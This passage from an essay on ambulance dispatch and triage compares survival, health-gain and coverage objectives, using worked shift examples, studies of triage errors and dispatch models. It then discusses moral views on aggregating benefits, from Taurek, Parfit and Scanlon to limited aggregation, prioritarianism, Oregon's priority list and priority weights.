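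Maximising survival can also favour towns more strongly than maximising coverage does. In an artificial example from the same paper, two places are 18 minutes apart, and one has ten times as many calls as the other. With a nine-minute limit, a coverage model puts the station halfway between them, where it covers everybody. On the Ontario curve, moving the station into the busier place raises the expected number of survivors almost sevenfold, but lowers a patient's chance of survival in the quieter place from about 4.6% to 0.5%.

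The choice of time limit can affect this balance too. In Hanover County, Virginia, placing ambulances to reach as many calls as possible within seven or eight minutes also gave the highest patient survival, so a service can keep a simple target that approximates survival well, at least in a county like Hanover. Limits of nine and ten minutes, however, produced more equal outcomes and better survival in rural areas.

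### The shift example with health gains

Survival alone is too narrow a measure for the lightly injured. In their Edmonton calculations, Erkut and colleagues assumed that the risk of death on non-urgent calls is negligible, so these calls occupy ambulances without adding to the score. In the shift example, a survival objective would send the crew to all three severely injured patients as long as treatment improved their chances at all. The crew would then have 60 minutes left, enough to treat three lightly injured patients, but treating them would score no higher than leaving the ambulance idle.

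A health score avoids this. The score runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and the measure is how much treatment raises it. A lightly injured patient scores 0.9 without treatment and 1.0 with it, a gain of 0.1. In version A of the example, treatment raises each severely injured patient's score from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. In version B, it raises the score only to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. As before, the ambulance has 240 minutes, and each severely injured patient takes as long as three lightly injured ones.

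| Severely injured served | Lightly injured served | Total gain, version A | Total gain, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

In version A, a dispatcher that maximizes the plain sum now serves all three severely injured patients. Counting patients failed in this version because it gave a rescue and a bandage equal weight. Measuring what each patient gains fixes this without changing the aggregation rule.

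In version B, the plan with the highest total gain again abandons the severely injured, even though each of them gains twice as much from treatment as a lightly injured patient. Treating one severely injured patient produces a gain of 0.2, while treating three lightly injured patients takes the same time and produces a total gain of 0.3. A better measure can't fix this, because the scores already describe the benefits correctly. People who reject the plan in the top row must object to adding up the gains in this way, and whether they are right is a moral question. The dividing line between the two versions is a gain of 0.3 per severely injured patient, at which all four plans score the same.

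When the software leaves out the severely injured, an engineer can't tell from that alone whether the problem is the measure of benefit or the goal of maximizing the total. To find out, the engineer can enter honest estimates of what each patient would gain and run the software again. If the new plan includes the severely injured, the old measure was at fault. If it still leaves them out, the service has to decide whether it accepts maximizing the total gain.

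The example ignores deterioration, since it gives a patient the same benefit at the start of the shift as three hours later. Suppose that in version A each severely injured patient's possible gain falls by 0.2 for every hour they wait, while the lightly injured lose nothing. If the crew treats the severely injured first, they gain 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. As in version B, the third now adds less than the three lightly injured people the crew could treat instead, so the crew gets the highest total by treating two severely injured patients and leaving the third.

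Current disaster models still add up benefits. Li and Kuang (2026), in *An integrated decision framework and optimization model*, plan the response to a large city emergency in two stages. The first stage minimises the arrival time of the last required rescue team, and the second schedules hospital staff to maximise the total benefit of treatment. They call the second stage "equity-aware", but maximising total benefit can mean passing over a patient who needs a long operation and gains little from it, as in version B.

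### When saving the most lives means leaving the worst injured

The conflict in version B can occur even without points for minor injuries, when every patient's life is at risk and the only aim is to save as many as possible. A survival objective ranks patients by how much treatment would improve their chance of living, not by how severe their injuries are. A person who is very likely to die whatever the crew does therefore ranks below someone with a serious but treatable injury.

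Mass-casualty triage has long accounted for this with an "expectant" category, for living patients whom the crew doesn't expect to save. They get the black tag or, in some schemes, a separate colour. The category depends on the circumstances as well as the injury. A man with severe burns and a head injury might get a whole trauma team on an ordinary day and an expectant tag after an earthquake. If more ambulances arrive, crews should reassess him, because the reason for passing him over may no longer apply. Expectant patients should also get pain relief and company where possible, but this care has no value under an objective that counts only survivors.

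The Sacco triage method, developed in the United States in the 2000s, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Crews score each patient from 0 to 12 on breathing, pulse and movement. The method uses the score to estimate how likely the patient is to survive and how quickly that chance will fall. It then finds the order of treatment and transport that maximises the expected number of survivors with the resources available. A patient with a mid-range score can therefore go ahead of one with a very low score who would gain little from treatment.

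An example shows when such an order saves more lives. Suppose one red patient needs an ambulance for 60 minutes and each yellow patient needs one for 30. The red patient has a 50% chance of surviving if a crew starts at once, 20% after half an hour, and none after an hour. Each yellow patient's chance starts at 90% and falls by 10 percentage points per hour of waiting. The table gives the expected number of survivors.

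| Yellow patients | Ambulances | Red patient first | Red patient last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.55 | 4.65 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.35 | 5.10 |

With one ambulance, taking the red patient first makes every yellow patient wait another hour, which lowers each one's chance of survival by 0.1. Taking him last eliminates his 0.5 chance of survival. He should therefore go first if there are fewer than five yellow patients and last if there are more, although his injuries are the same in both cases. With six yellow patients and a second ambulance, he should go first instead of last, because some of the yellow patients no longer have to wait behind him.

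The case for passing over the most severely injured is thus stronger when many other patients' chances are falling, ambulances are few, and the benefit to the severely injured patient is small or quickly vanishing. A long treatment time adds to the case because it delays everyone else. Similarly, Argon, Ziya and Righter modelled patients with limited lifetimes and found that when those with the least time left also take longest to treat, the best order generally depends on how many patients of each kind are waiting. A protocol that sets priorities by injuries alone can't adjust the order to those numbers.

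The calculation depends on the number of casualties, though, and early counts after a disaster are often wrong. In the example, a crew that believes there are six yellow patients leaves the red patient until last. If there are really four, the mistake lowers the expected number of survivors by only 0.1, but it takes away the red patient's entire 50% chance of survival.

A mistaken expectant tag can also go unnoticed. If the crew passes over a man and he dies, his death appears to confirm that nobody could have saved him, even if prompt treatment would have. Software trained on such records would learn that patients like him rarely survive and would give them low scores. To estimate what treatment would achieve, analysts need data on similar patients whom crews did treat, and there may be very few of them after a disaster.

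### Uncertain curves and misjudged patients

Most published survival functions for ambulance work describe cardiac arrest. Erkut and colleagues found only one notable exception, a study of heart attacks, and hoped researchers would produce curves for other emergencies. Until they do, a planner who maximises survival has to use the cardiac arrest curve or guess. The evidence for cardiac arrest may also be a poor guide to the average urgent call. In *Response time effectiveness* (2002), Blackwell and Kaufman studied an urban service for 620,000 people and found little evidence that a stricter response-time requirement would improve survival unless it was five minutes or less.

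Even a perfect curve doesn't help if the call-taker applies it to the wrong patient. In *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, McLay and Mayorga (2013) model which ambulance to send when the priority assigned over the phone may differ from the true one. Patients have three priority levels, and McLay and Mayorga compared treating the middle level as high-risk with treating it as low-risk. Real services face the same choice whenever a caller's answers are ambiguous.

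Park and Lee studied the errors in a simulation of Songpa-gu, a dense district of Seoul with six ambulances and about 128 calls a day. They assumed that 24.8% of patients are at high risk. An advanced ambulance can treat anyone, while a basic one can properly treat only low-risk patients. If a basic crew reaches a high-risk patient, the model counts that patient as untreated until they arrive at the hospital.

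Park and Lee distrusted survival functions, so they used a risk index based on minutes. Each minute of delay counts 1 for a high-risk patient and 0.25 for a low-risk one. A high-risk patient who waits more than 7 minutes for proper care adds another 30. If an ambulance with an advanced crew reaches a high-risk patient after 6 minutes, the index is 6. If the crew is basic, spends 22 minutes on the scene (about the average in the model) and then drives for 5 minutes, proper care starts after 33 minutes and the index is 63.

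That difference explains their main finding, that under-triage does much more harm than over-triage. Missing a high-risk patient hurts that person directly, while sending an advanced ambulance to a low-risk patient does harm only if somebody else needs it in the meantime. The index rose sharply when under-triage went from zero to 10%, but only gradually as over-triage increased. Park and Lee therefore recommend classifying unclear cases as high-risk.

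Even small error rates matter because so many patients are at low risk. If call-takers misjudge 10% of each group, about one in 28 patients they classify as low-risk is actually at high risk, and about a quarter of those they classify as high-risk are actually at low risk.

Park and Lee also trained a dispatch policy by reinforcement learning. It lowered the risk index by 11.2% on average, compared with a policy that minimised the expected risk of the current decision and ignored future calls. Patients classified as high-risk almost always got the nearest suitable ambulance, while about 30% of those classified as low-risk got one from further away. As under-triage became more common, the policy more often sent the nearest advanced ambulance to patients labelled low-risk, because protecting the severely injured when labels are unreliable requires treating apparently minor cases better too.

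Over-triage did little harm in the simulation, where patients rarely had to wait for an ambulance to become free. It may do more harm in a disaster. After a train crash, every advanced ambulance sent to a minor injury could leave a severely injured person without one.

Avoiding under-triage can require many false alarms. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm* (2022) used data on 11,971 road crashes in Perth, Australia, to predict which ones needed an ambulance with lights and sirens. The chosen model, a decision tree, combined the existing dispatch codes with facts a bystander could report, such as whether anyone was trapped or an airbag had gone off. Its under-triage rate was 2.7% and its over-triage rate was 84.8%. The usual trauma guideline allows 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage.

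These two rates are defined differently from those in Park and Lee's work. Of the crashes for which the model recommended lights and sirens, 84.8% didn't need them. Of the crashes it rated as less urgent, 2.7% did. The 2.7% isn't the share of all urgent crashes that the model missed, which also depends on how many crashes it rated as less urgent. The researchers got different trees by raising the penalty for missing an urgent crash. At the extreme, under-triage fell to zero because the model recommended lights and sirens for every crash, which doesn't help a dispatcher decide who should go first.

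Crews who can see the patient also make serious errors, or at least decisions that look like errors afterwards. The University of Gothenburg's *More lives could be saved if ambulance staff receive AI assistance* describes a study of more than 47,000 incidents in the Swedish Trauma Registry between 2013 and 2020. Of the seriously injured patients, 40% didn't go directly to a university hospital, which has the resources to treat all types of injury. Of those without serious injuries, 45% did go to one. All the prediction models in the study sorted patients better than the crews had.

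These figures concern which hospital crews chose, not whom they helped first, and they may overstate how often crews misjudged an injury. A crew might recognise a serious injury and still drive to a nearer hospital because the patient wouldn't survive a longer journey. The models also worked from registry data after the event. The researchers expect large clinical trials to be necessary before crews can rely on such tools.

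The Swedish researchers also report that crews often overestimate how seriously younger people are injured in road accidents. They often rate older people who have fallen as only slightly injured, although internal bleeding may suddenly put their lives in danger. A dispatch system that maximised health gain would then underestimate how much an old woman with a hidden bleed could gain. It could leave her until last even in version A, where a correct estimate would have sent the ambulance to her first.

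## Arguments for and against giving up a few severely injured people for many others

In version B of the shift example, the largest total health gain comes from treating the twelve lightly injured patients, who gain 0.1 each, and leaving behind the three severely injured ones, who would gain 0.2 each. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones, and the main positions imply different choices in version B.

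### The case for the largest total

The argument for maximising the total has four premises:

1. A gain of a given size matters equally, whoever receives it.
2. More gain is better than less.
3. Gains to different people add up, so twelve gains of 0.1 come to 1.2.
4. A service should choose the plan with the best result.

The crew should therefore treat the twelve, for a total of 1.2, rather than the three severely injured and three of the others, for a total of 0.9.

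Premise 1 is attractive because it rules out favouring a rich patient over a poor one, but it also rules out giving a gain extra weight because the recipient is badly off. Premise 2 is hard to deny. If the crew could help one more patient without taking time from anyone else, it should. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, although some critics accept it and reject premise 4.

The argument is most persuasive when lives are at stake on both sides. In the earlier example with one ambulance, one red patient and six yellow ones, taking the red patient last saved an average of 0.1 more lives per accident. Over a hundred such accidents, a service that always took the red patient first would lose about ten more people, and nobody could identify those ten afterwards.

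One can also defend the largest total without adding up different people's gains. Suppose the seven casualties had agreed on a rule before the accident, without knowing which injury each would have. Each would have had a 66.4% chance of surviving if the red patient went last and 65.0% if he went first, so each would have had a selfish reason to choose the rule that put him last. In version B, someone equally likely to be any of the fifteen patients can expect a gain of 0.08 from the plan that treats the twelve and 0.06 from the plan that treats the three. The economist John Harsanyi gave this kind of argument its classic form in the 1950s.

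The argument assumes that people care only about their average prospects. Someone who dreads being left with a score of 0.1 might accept a lower average in return for protection, as people do when they buy insurance. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually choose in such a position. The argument also assumes that people don't know their own circumstances, but real people often do. A villager knows that she lives far from the ambulance station, and a man with a serious chronic illness knows that he is likely to need long journeys to hospital and may gain less from them than others would.

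### Taurek's coin toss

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects the idea that five deaths are worse than one. In his main example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. A throughput objective creates the same conflict over an hour of ambulance time. If Taurek knew none of the six, he would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance, whereas most people would save the five. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

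Taurek argues that if the drug belonged to David, he would do nothing wrong by taking it. If David may put his own life first, Taurek reasons, someone else who owns the drug may also put David's life first. He concludes that no general duty to save the five can rest on their deaths being worse. David could ask "Worse for whom?", since his own death is the worse outcome for him.

Taurek also doubts that losses to different people add up to anything that matters. Many people can each have a minor headache without anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one because together the five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's lost arm because that person will miss it, and none of the five people stands to lose more than David does.

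The best-known reply is Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Many people think that you may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander, who loses nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. The permission to put yourself first applies to your own losses, and Parfit thinks that David's permission works the same way. A dispatcher, like the bystander, loses nothing herself by sending an ambulance to one address rather than another, so the permission does not extend to her.

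Parfit also argues that suffering can be added up across people. A person might reasonably judge fifty headaches worse for her than one migraine. Fifty headaches in fifty different people can involve about as much suffering as fifty in one person, even though nobody feels all of it. Taurek claims that a coin toss shows equal concern. Parfit replies, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

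Tossing a coin also makes it hard to rank outcomes consistently. Suppose a crew can rescue Anna from one car or Ben and Carl from another. Taurek would toss a coin, and he would do the same if the choice were only between Anna and Ben. If a coin toss means that two outcomes are equally good, rescuing Ben and Carl is no better than rescuing Ben and leaving Carl to die, which is absurd. A defender of Taurek can say that the coin expresses equal concern for people and doesn't rank outcomes. *Don't Count on Taurek* nevertheless uses an improved version of an argument by the philosopher Michael Otsuka to conclude that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

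Taurek makes an exception for public resources. In his example, the captain of a coast guard ship must choose between rescuing a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the islanders own the ship together and could all have agreed in advance to save as many people as possible. Each islander would agree because the policy gives him the best chance of rescue as long as he doesn't know where he will be, and he wouldn't have to believe that five deaths are worse than one.

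The exception fails if people do know. Islanders in the south could see that the policy favours the north and could fairly ask for an equal chance, a smaller contribution or compensation. Parfit thinks the northerners should pay the southerners' share. For an ambulance service, this suggests that a village with slower cover might be owed lower taxes or a local team of volunteer responders, but not a coin toss over every ambulance.

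Taurek's argument implies that the number of lightly injured patients in version B, twelve, doesn't strengthen their case. It also doesn't oblige the crew to help the severely injured just because each of them would gain more. But a public ambulance should follow whatever policy everyone could have agreed to in advance, which might well be to maximise the total. Taurek admits that it isn't obvious how to apply his approach when the possible groups overlap, as they do in version B, where some lightly injured patients appear in several plans. Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that Taurek's position was weaker than the usual reading of it, which requires giving everyone the greatest possible equal chance.

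### Scanlon's transmitter room

In Taurek's example, lives are at stake on both sides, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case in which one person suffers badly and a great many others would suffer only slightly (*What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram, 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, but many people are watching a World Cup match that won't end for another hour. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait.

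If each viewer's annoyance is a ten-thousandth as bad as Jones's hour of pain, maximising the total means leaving him there once the audience exceeds ten thousand. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram, perhaps half in jest, doubts that most people share this view. The case shows many readers what is at issue, because no single viewer could tell Jones that missing 15 minutes of football is worse than his pain.

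Scanlon's theory, contractualism, builds on this thought. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them personally, so a viewer can't add the other viewers' annoyance to his own. For version B, the simplest reading of the theory compares one patient with another. A severely injured patient can object to losing a gain of 0.2, and a lightly injured one to losing a gain of 0.1, so the crew should take the three severely injured first and use the last hour for three of the others.

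The theory has difficulty when the individual complaints are equal. If five swimmers are trapped on one rock and a sixth on another, each can complain of being left to drown, but none can complain on behalf of the others. The theory therefore seems to support tossing a coin, as Taurek proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply in which the sixth swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five. If the lifeguard still tossed a coin, the other four could object that she was acting as if they weren't there, so their claims should break the tie.

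Nearly equal complaints are harder to deal with. The encyclopedia gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The single person has the slightly larger complaint, so there is no tie to break, but sparing him at the expense of the million seems indefensible. A dispatch rule that compared patients one at a time would have the same fault, because it would send the only ambulance to a patient with a 51% gain in survival ahead of several patients with gains of 50% each.

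Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now thinks that his formulation has "some serious problems". He stresses that the theory assesses general principles rather than single acts, because people have to live under a principle for years. Small burdens can then add up within one person's life, which gives the lightly injured a better argument in version B than they had when each had only one complaint. Suppose a resident expects four minor injuries and one severe injury over her lifetime, the same ratio as among the fifteen patients. A service that always treats minor injuries first gives her 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. One that treats severe injuries first gives her 0.2 for the severe injury and, on average, 0.1 for the minor ones, because it has time for only one in four of them. Her total is then 0.3, so she could prefer the first service for her own sake.

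That calculation has a serious gap, because a woman whom the ambulance leaves at 0.1 may not live to have her later sprains treated. Real people also differ from the average resident, and some are severely injured before they have had any minor injuries. Scanlon gives a further reason to favour the severely injured, which he calls security. People have strong reason to want assurance about how others will treat them, as well as good treatment on each occasion. Knowing that an ambulance will come if they are badly hurt may matter to people all their lives, even if they never need one. A health score that starts at the moment of the call doesn't include this benefit.

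### Counting only claims that are large enough

Many people want to free Jones no matter how many viewers there are, but would also spare a million people from almost a century of agony. Limited aggregation is meant to accommodate both judgments by letting only some claims add up. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, the philosopher Frances Kamm first outlined this position in 2007, and Alex Voorhoeve worked it out in full. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) starts from the common judgments that saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot.

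Under Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, a claim is relevant if it is strong enough to count against the strongest competing claim, and one should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes that a person's claim is relevant only if one could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can sympathise with somebody who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but not with somebody who would let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat. In a survey that Voorhoeve reports, a substantial majority shared the judgments behind the view.

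Kamm had used an earlier example to show how little such a claim can matter. A rescuer can save either of two people, and saving the second would also cure a bystander's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't even break the tie, because each of the two deserves an equal chance of living. Software that adds up gains would always choose the second person.

In version B, the result depends on how one measures the strength of a claim. If only the size of the gain counts, the lightly injured patients' claims are probably relevant, because their gain of 0.1 is half the severely injured patients' gain of 0.2. The crew should then treat the twelve lightly injured patients first. But the severely injured are also close to death, with a score of 0.1, while the others already have 0.9. It would be hard to sympathise with someone who wanted a sprained wrist treated before a person in that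 condition. If the lightly injured patients' claims are irrelevant for that reason, the crew should treat the three severely injured patients first, even if there were twelve hundred people with sprained wrists.

The main theoretical difficulty is that limited aggregation can rank options in a circle. Suppose a threatened death counts as a claim of 100 points, the loss of an arm as 30 and a bad fracture as 8. A claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

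| Choice | Relevant claims | Group to help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 4 arms | 100 against 120 | 4 arms |
| 4 arms or 16 fractures | 120 against 128 | 16 fractures |
| 16 fractures or 1 death | 0 against 100 | 1 death |

Preventing the fractures is better than preventing the arm injuries, which is better than preventing the death, which is better than preventing the fractures. Critics build longer chains from smaller steps, in which each harm is only slightly less bad than the one before and affects many more people. Someone who accepts every step, and who thinks that "better than" can't form a cycle, must accept letting a person die to prevent enough headaches. Defenders of limited aggregation have to reject a step or accept the cycle. If they accept the cycle, an engineer can't represent their view with a scoring formula, because the first plan would have to score higher than the second,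 the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first.

Another objection to limited aggregation, associated with Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation*, is that its verdicts depend on how claims are grouped. Suppose four people at one crash site will each lose an arm and sixteen people at a second site have fractures. With the numbers above, the only crew goes to the second site. If each site also had one dying person, the fractures would no longer be relevant, because the strongest claim at the other site would be a life. The first site would then have 100 + 120 = 220 points and the second only 100, so the crew should go to the first site, even though the two added claims are equally strong and on opposite sides.

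Comparing every claim with the strongest one at either site doesn't help. If a dying person is found only at the second site, the sixteen fractures there become irrelevant, and that site's score falls from 128 points to 100. It then ranks below the four threatened arms, so it loses priority because somebody there is dying. Such software could also make different decisions when run for each district separately than when run for all districts together.

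Van Gils's thesis on limited aggregation discusses a further objection, from Privitera, that Voorhoeve's test becomes implausible with three or more groups, and suggests matching claims against each other in sequence. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a threshold approach. If a service fixed the boundary in advance, treating anything below 25 points as minor whatever the competing claims were, the circle in the table would disappear. But then a single claim of 26 points would outweigh any number of claims of 24, much like the eight-minute cutoff in the English target.

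Risk creates a more practical problem for emergency services. In the example with yellow patients, each of them loses ten percentage points of survival chance if the red patient goes first, while he loses fifty if he goes last. A service could treat each ten-point loss as a small claim, equivalent to a tenth of a life, and perhaps as an irrelevant one. But if a hundred yellow patients waited behind the red patient, about ten of them would die who could have lived, and each of those deaths would be as bad as his. A service that uses limited aggregation for triage therefore has to decide whether to compare the risks before treatment or the deaths afterwards, because the two methods can rank patients in opposite orders.

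### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Parfit's reply to Taurek also gives a different explanation of why people would help Jones. Perhaps what matters is how badly off he would be, rather than how his loss compares with anyone else's. To separate these explanations, Parfit asks whether a doctor should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the larger harm, but helping the one person leaves many people with both conditions, while helping the many leaves only one person with both. Someone who would help the many can't believe that preventing the largest individual harm always comes first.

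In a later example from Parfit, everyone faces 100 days of pain, and a doctor can spare one patient all 100 days or spare every patient ten days. Comparing individual gains favours helping the one patient. Parfit considers this conclusion clearly wrong when a great many people are equally badly off.

Parfit developed this idea into a position known as prioritarianism, and returned to it in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It rejects premise 1 of the argument for the total but keeps premise 3, because the weighted benefits still add up. Even Scanlon is inclined to agree that the strength of a reason to help someone can depend on how badly off they would be without help.

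In version B, an hour of ambulance time produces a gain of 0.2 for one severely injured patient or a total of 0.3 for three lightly injured ones, so helping the severely injured is better if their gains count more than 1.5 times as much. At a factor of 2, the plan that treats all three severely injured patients scores 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the plan that treats only the lightly injured still scores 1.2. Prioritarianism doesn't by itself determine whether the factor should be 1.2 or 20, so two people who both accept it can disagree about version B.

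This view can recommend different actions than valuing equality does, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a service cared only about the gap between the healthiest patient and the sickest. At the start of version B the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and treating the three severely injured patients narrows it to 0.6. If the crew uses its remaining hour to treat three lightly injured people, their scores rise to 1.0 and the gap widens to 0.7, so the service would prefer the crew to do nothing with that hour. A prioritarian would treat them, because their gains still count, though less than a severely injured patient's.

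Parfit's levelling-down objection is that anyone who values equality for its own sake has to see something good in making the better-off worse off, even when nobody benefits. Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, and that the loss of health outweighs it in such cases. An intermediate position compares people's claims but lets each claim depend on how the person fares relative to rivals. *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (Lange, 2016) examines the dispute between that position and a form of prioritarianism over what makes a claim strong.

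Prioritarianism is easier to program than limited aggregation because it gives every plan a score and its rankings can't be circular. But enough small benefits can still outweigh a large one. With a factor of 2, a severely injured patient's weighted gain of 0.4 is less than the total of 0.5 for five lightly injured patients who gain 0.1 each, and Jones still has to wait if the audience is large enough. People who find that unacceptable however many others benefit may prefer another option Parfit mentions, which keeps the sum but rejects premise 4. On this view, a million small pains can be a worse outcome than one person's agony, but that person still has the more urgent claim to help.

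### Oregon's list and the rule of rescue

Around 1990, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer kinds of treatment. To rank the treatments, a state commission estimated how much each one would improve a patient's quality of life, how long the improvement would last and what the treatment would cost. It then ordered them by cost per unit of benefit. Ranking patients by score per minute of ambulance time is the same kind of calculation.

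Hadorn (1991), in *Setting health care priorities in Oregon*, reported that the first draft of the state's priority list ranked dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, and splints for painful jaw joints just above operations for appendicitis. A cap cost about $38 and the ectopic pregnancy operation about $4,000. The commission estimated that the operation also did about a hundred times as much good, so the two were almost equally cost-effective. The formula had worked as designed, but the commissioners found the result unacceptable and stopped using cost-effectiveness as the sole basis for the list.

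Their revised method sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first, with treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top and those that barely improve quality of life at the bottom. *Priority setting* (Dixon and Welch, 1991) describes a completed ranking of 714 condition-treatment pairs, based on a cost-utility formula and public attitudes and values.

Hadorn attributed the failure to the "rule of rescue", the strong duty people feel to save someone whose life is visibly in danger when they can. On this explanation, better data wouldn't have saved the list, because cost-effectiveness doesn't account for that duty. Other commentators blamed the data. If the commission had overestimated the benefit of a dental cap, for example, correcting the estimate would have moved caps down the list without changing the principle. Both explanations may be partly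 right, and the test that separates version A from version B would also distinguish between them.

The usual objection to the rule of rescue is that it favours identified people over unseen ones. A country may spend millions to reach one trapped miner but refuse to spend the same amount on safety equipment that would save ten miners over the next decade. Those ten are just as real, but nobody knows yet who they are. Dispatchers face a similar choice when deciding whether to hold back the last free ambulance for a future cardiac arrest. Sending it to the current caller feels like a duty, and people may never connect a later death for lack of an ambulance with that decision.

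This objection is weaker in the shift example, where all fifteen patients have already called. Preferring the severely injured there can't be a bias towards identified people, because the lightly injured are identified too. The bias also doesn't fully explain the reaction in Oregon, since the list ranked treatments, not individual patients. The commissioners may have imagined particular people, but they may also have thought that a life matters more than a hundred teeth. A service can accept that view about lives and still reject the bias by giving a future patient in mortal danger the same weight as a present one, adjusted for the chance that the call will come.

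### Disability, and combining several principles

The federal government raised a different objection to Oregon's plan in 1992 and refused to approve it. Officials argued that the plan's quality-of-life estimates undervalued the lives of disabled people and conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed those survey-based estimates from its method and won approval the next year.

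The problem applies to any objective that ranks patients by expected health gain. Suppose a man and a woman will both die without an ambulance, and each needs 60 minutes. On the health scale, he would return to 1.0, while she has used a wheelchair for years and would return to 0.7. Maximising the total sends the crew to him because saving him adds more. She loses her place because she was already disabled, although she may value her life as much as he values his. The 0.7 may also come from surveys of people without disabilities, who tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do.

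Giving priority to the worse off doesn't automatically help her, because both patients score zero if nobody comes and so are equally badly off at that moment. Parfit argued that such comparisons should be based on how well people's whole lives go, including past suffering. If the scale correctly rates her as having been worse off for years, a lifetime view gives her gain extra weight. A simpler remedy is to count every life saved as 1, whatever the person's health afterwards. This protects her from the quality-of-life discount, but she could still lose out if her condition lowers her chance of survival, or if the crew needs longer to move her and the objective divides her gain by the minutes taken.

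Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no single principle is enough. They examine eight, in four groups: treating people equally (by lottery or in order of arrival), favouring the worst off (the sickest or the youngest first), maximising benefits (the most lives or the best prognosis), and rewarding usefulness (future or past). Their proposal, the complete lives system, favours younger people who haven't yet had the chance to live a full life. It also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, a person's usefulness to others. Applying it to version B would require the patients' ages and how many years they stand to gain, which the example leaves out. Its use of prognosis can also bring back the disadvantage for disabled people.

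They leave out treating the sickest first, which seems to contradict ordinary ambulance practice. They do so because that rule is based only on how ill people are now. If a liver goes to the sickest patient today, someone who is slowly getting worse and will be just as sick next year may die as a result. In their view, treating the sickest first makes sense mainly if the shortage is temporary and the others can get help later. Livers remain scarce, but on an ordinary day an ambulance becomes free again within an hour or two, and a man with a sprained wrist will usually recover just as well if he waits. After an earthquake he may still be able to wait, but the yellow patients can't, which weakens the case for sending the crew to the worst injured first.

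## Priority weights and welfare functions

An ambulance service that accepts the prioritarian view that gains to the worst off should count for more must still specify how much more. It can multiply some patients' measures by a fixed number, called a priority weight. It can also use a welfare function, an aggregation rule that gives extra value to gains for people who are worse off. Both methods set a rate at which the software may trade one patient against others, and neither forbids any plan. A suitable rate depends heavily on what the service measures.

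### How large a weight has to be

Take the shift example, in which the software counts patients. Let each severely injured patient count $w$ and each lightly injured patient 1. A crew that takes $k$ of the severely injured has time for $12 - 3k$ of the others, so the score is

$$wk + (12 - 3k) = 12 + (w - 3)k.$$

| Weight | No severely injured served | 1 served | 2 served | 3 served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
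| 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

A weight of 2 does not change the plan. The software still leaves out all three severely injured patients, because each takes as much time as three other people but counts for only two. A manager who doubled the weight and saw the same plan might conclude that the setting was broken, although raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 would reverse the plan completely.

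The switch is sudden because the objective is linear. Each exchange of three lightly injured patients for one severely injured patient changes the score by the same amount, $w - 3$, so if one exchange raises the score, all of them do. Serving only one or two of the severely injured therefore never scores higher than both serving all of them and serving none. In real data, severely injured patients enter the plan one at a time because jobs differ in length. If the three severe jobs took 45, 60 and 90 minutes, those patients would enter at weights of roughly 2.25, 3 and 4.5, respectively.

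A fixed weight can therefore stop protecting severely injured patients when hospitals are full. Suppose a service chooses a weight of 4, and hospital queues then lengthen each severe job from 60 minutes to 90. Each severely injured patient now displaces 4.5 lightly injured ones, and the software drops all three again. The service could let the weight rise with the length of the job, but a weight exactly proportional to minutes would only make the two groups score equally per minute of ambulance time. A weight that rises faster than that would favor long jobs, whether the patient's injuries or a slow handover made them long.

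The weight a service needs also depends on what it measures. If it measures health gains instead of counting patients, the severely injured need no extra weight in version A and still need a weight above 1.5 in version B. A service that set the weight at 4 to make up for counting patients, and kept it after switching to health gains, would be correcting the same fault twice. It would put one severely injured patient who gains 0.1 ahead of three lightly injured patients who gain 0.1 each.

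### NICE's weights for severe illness

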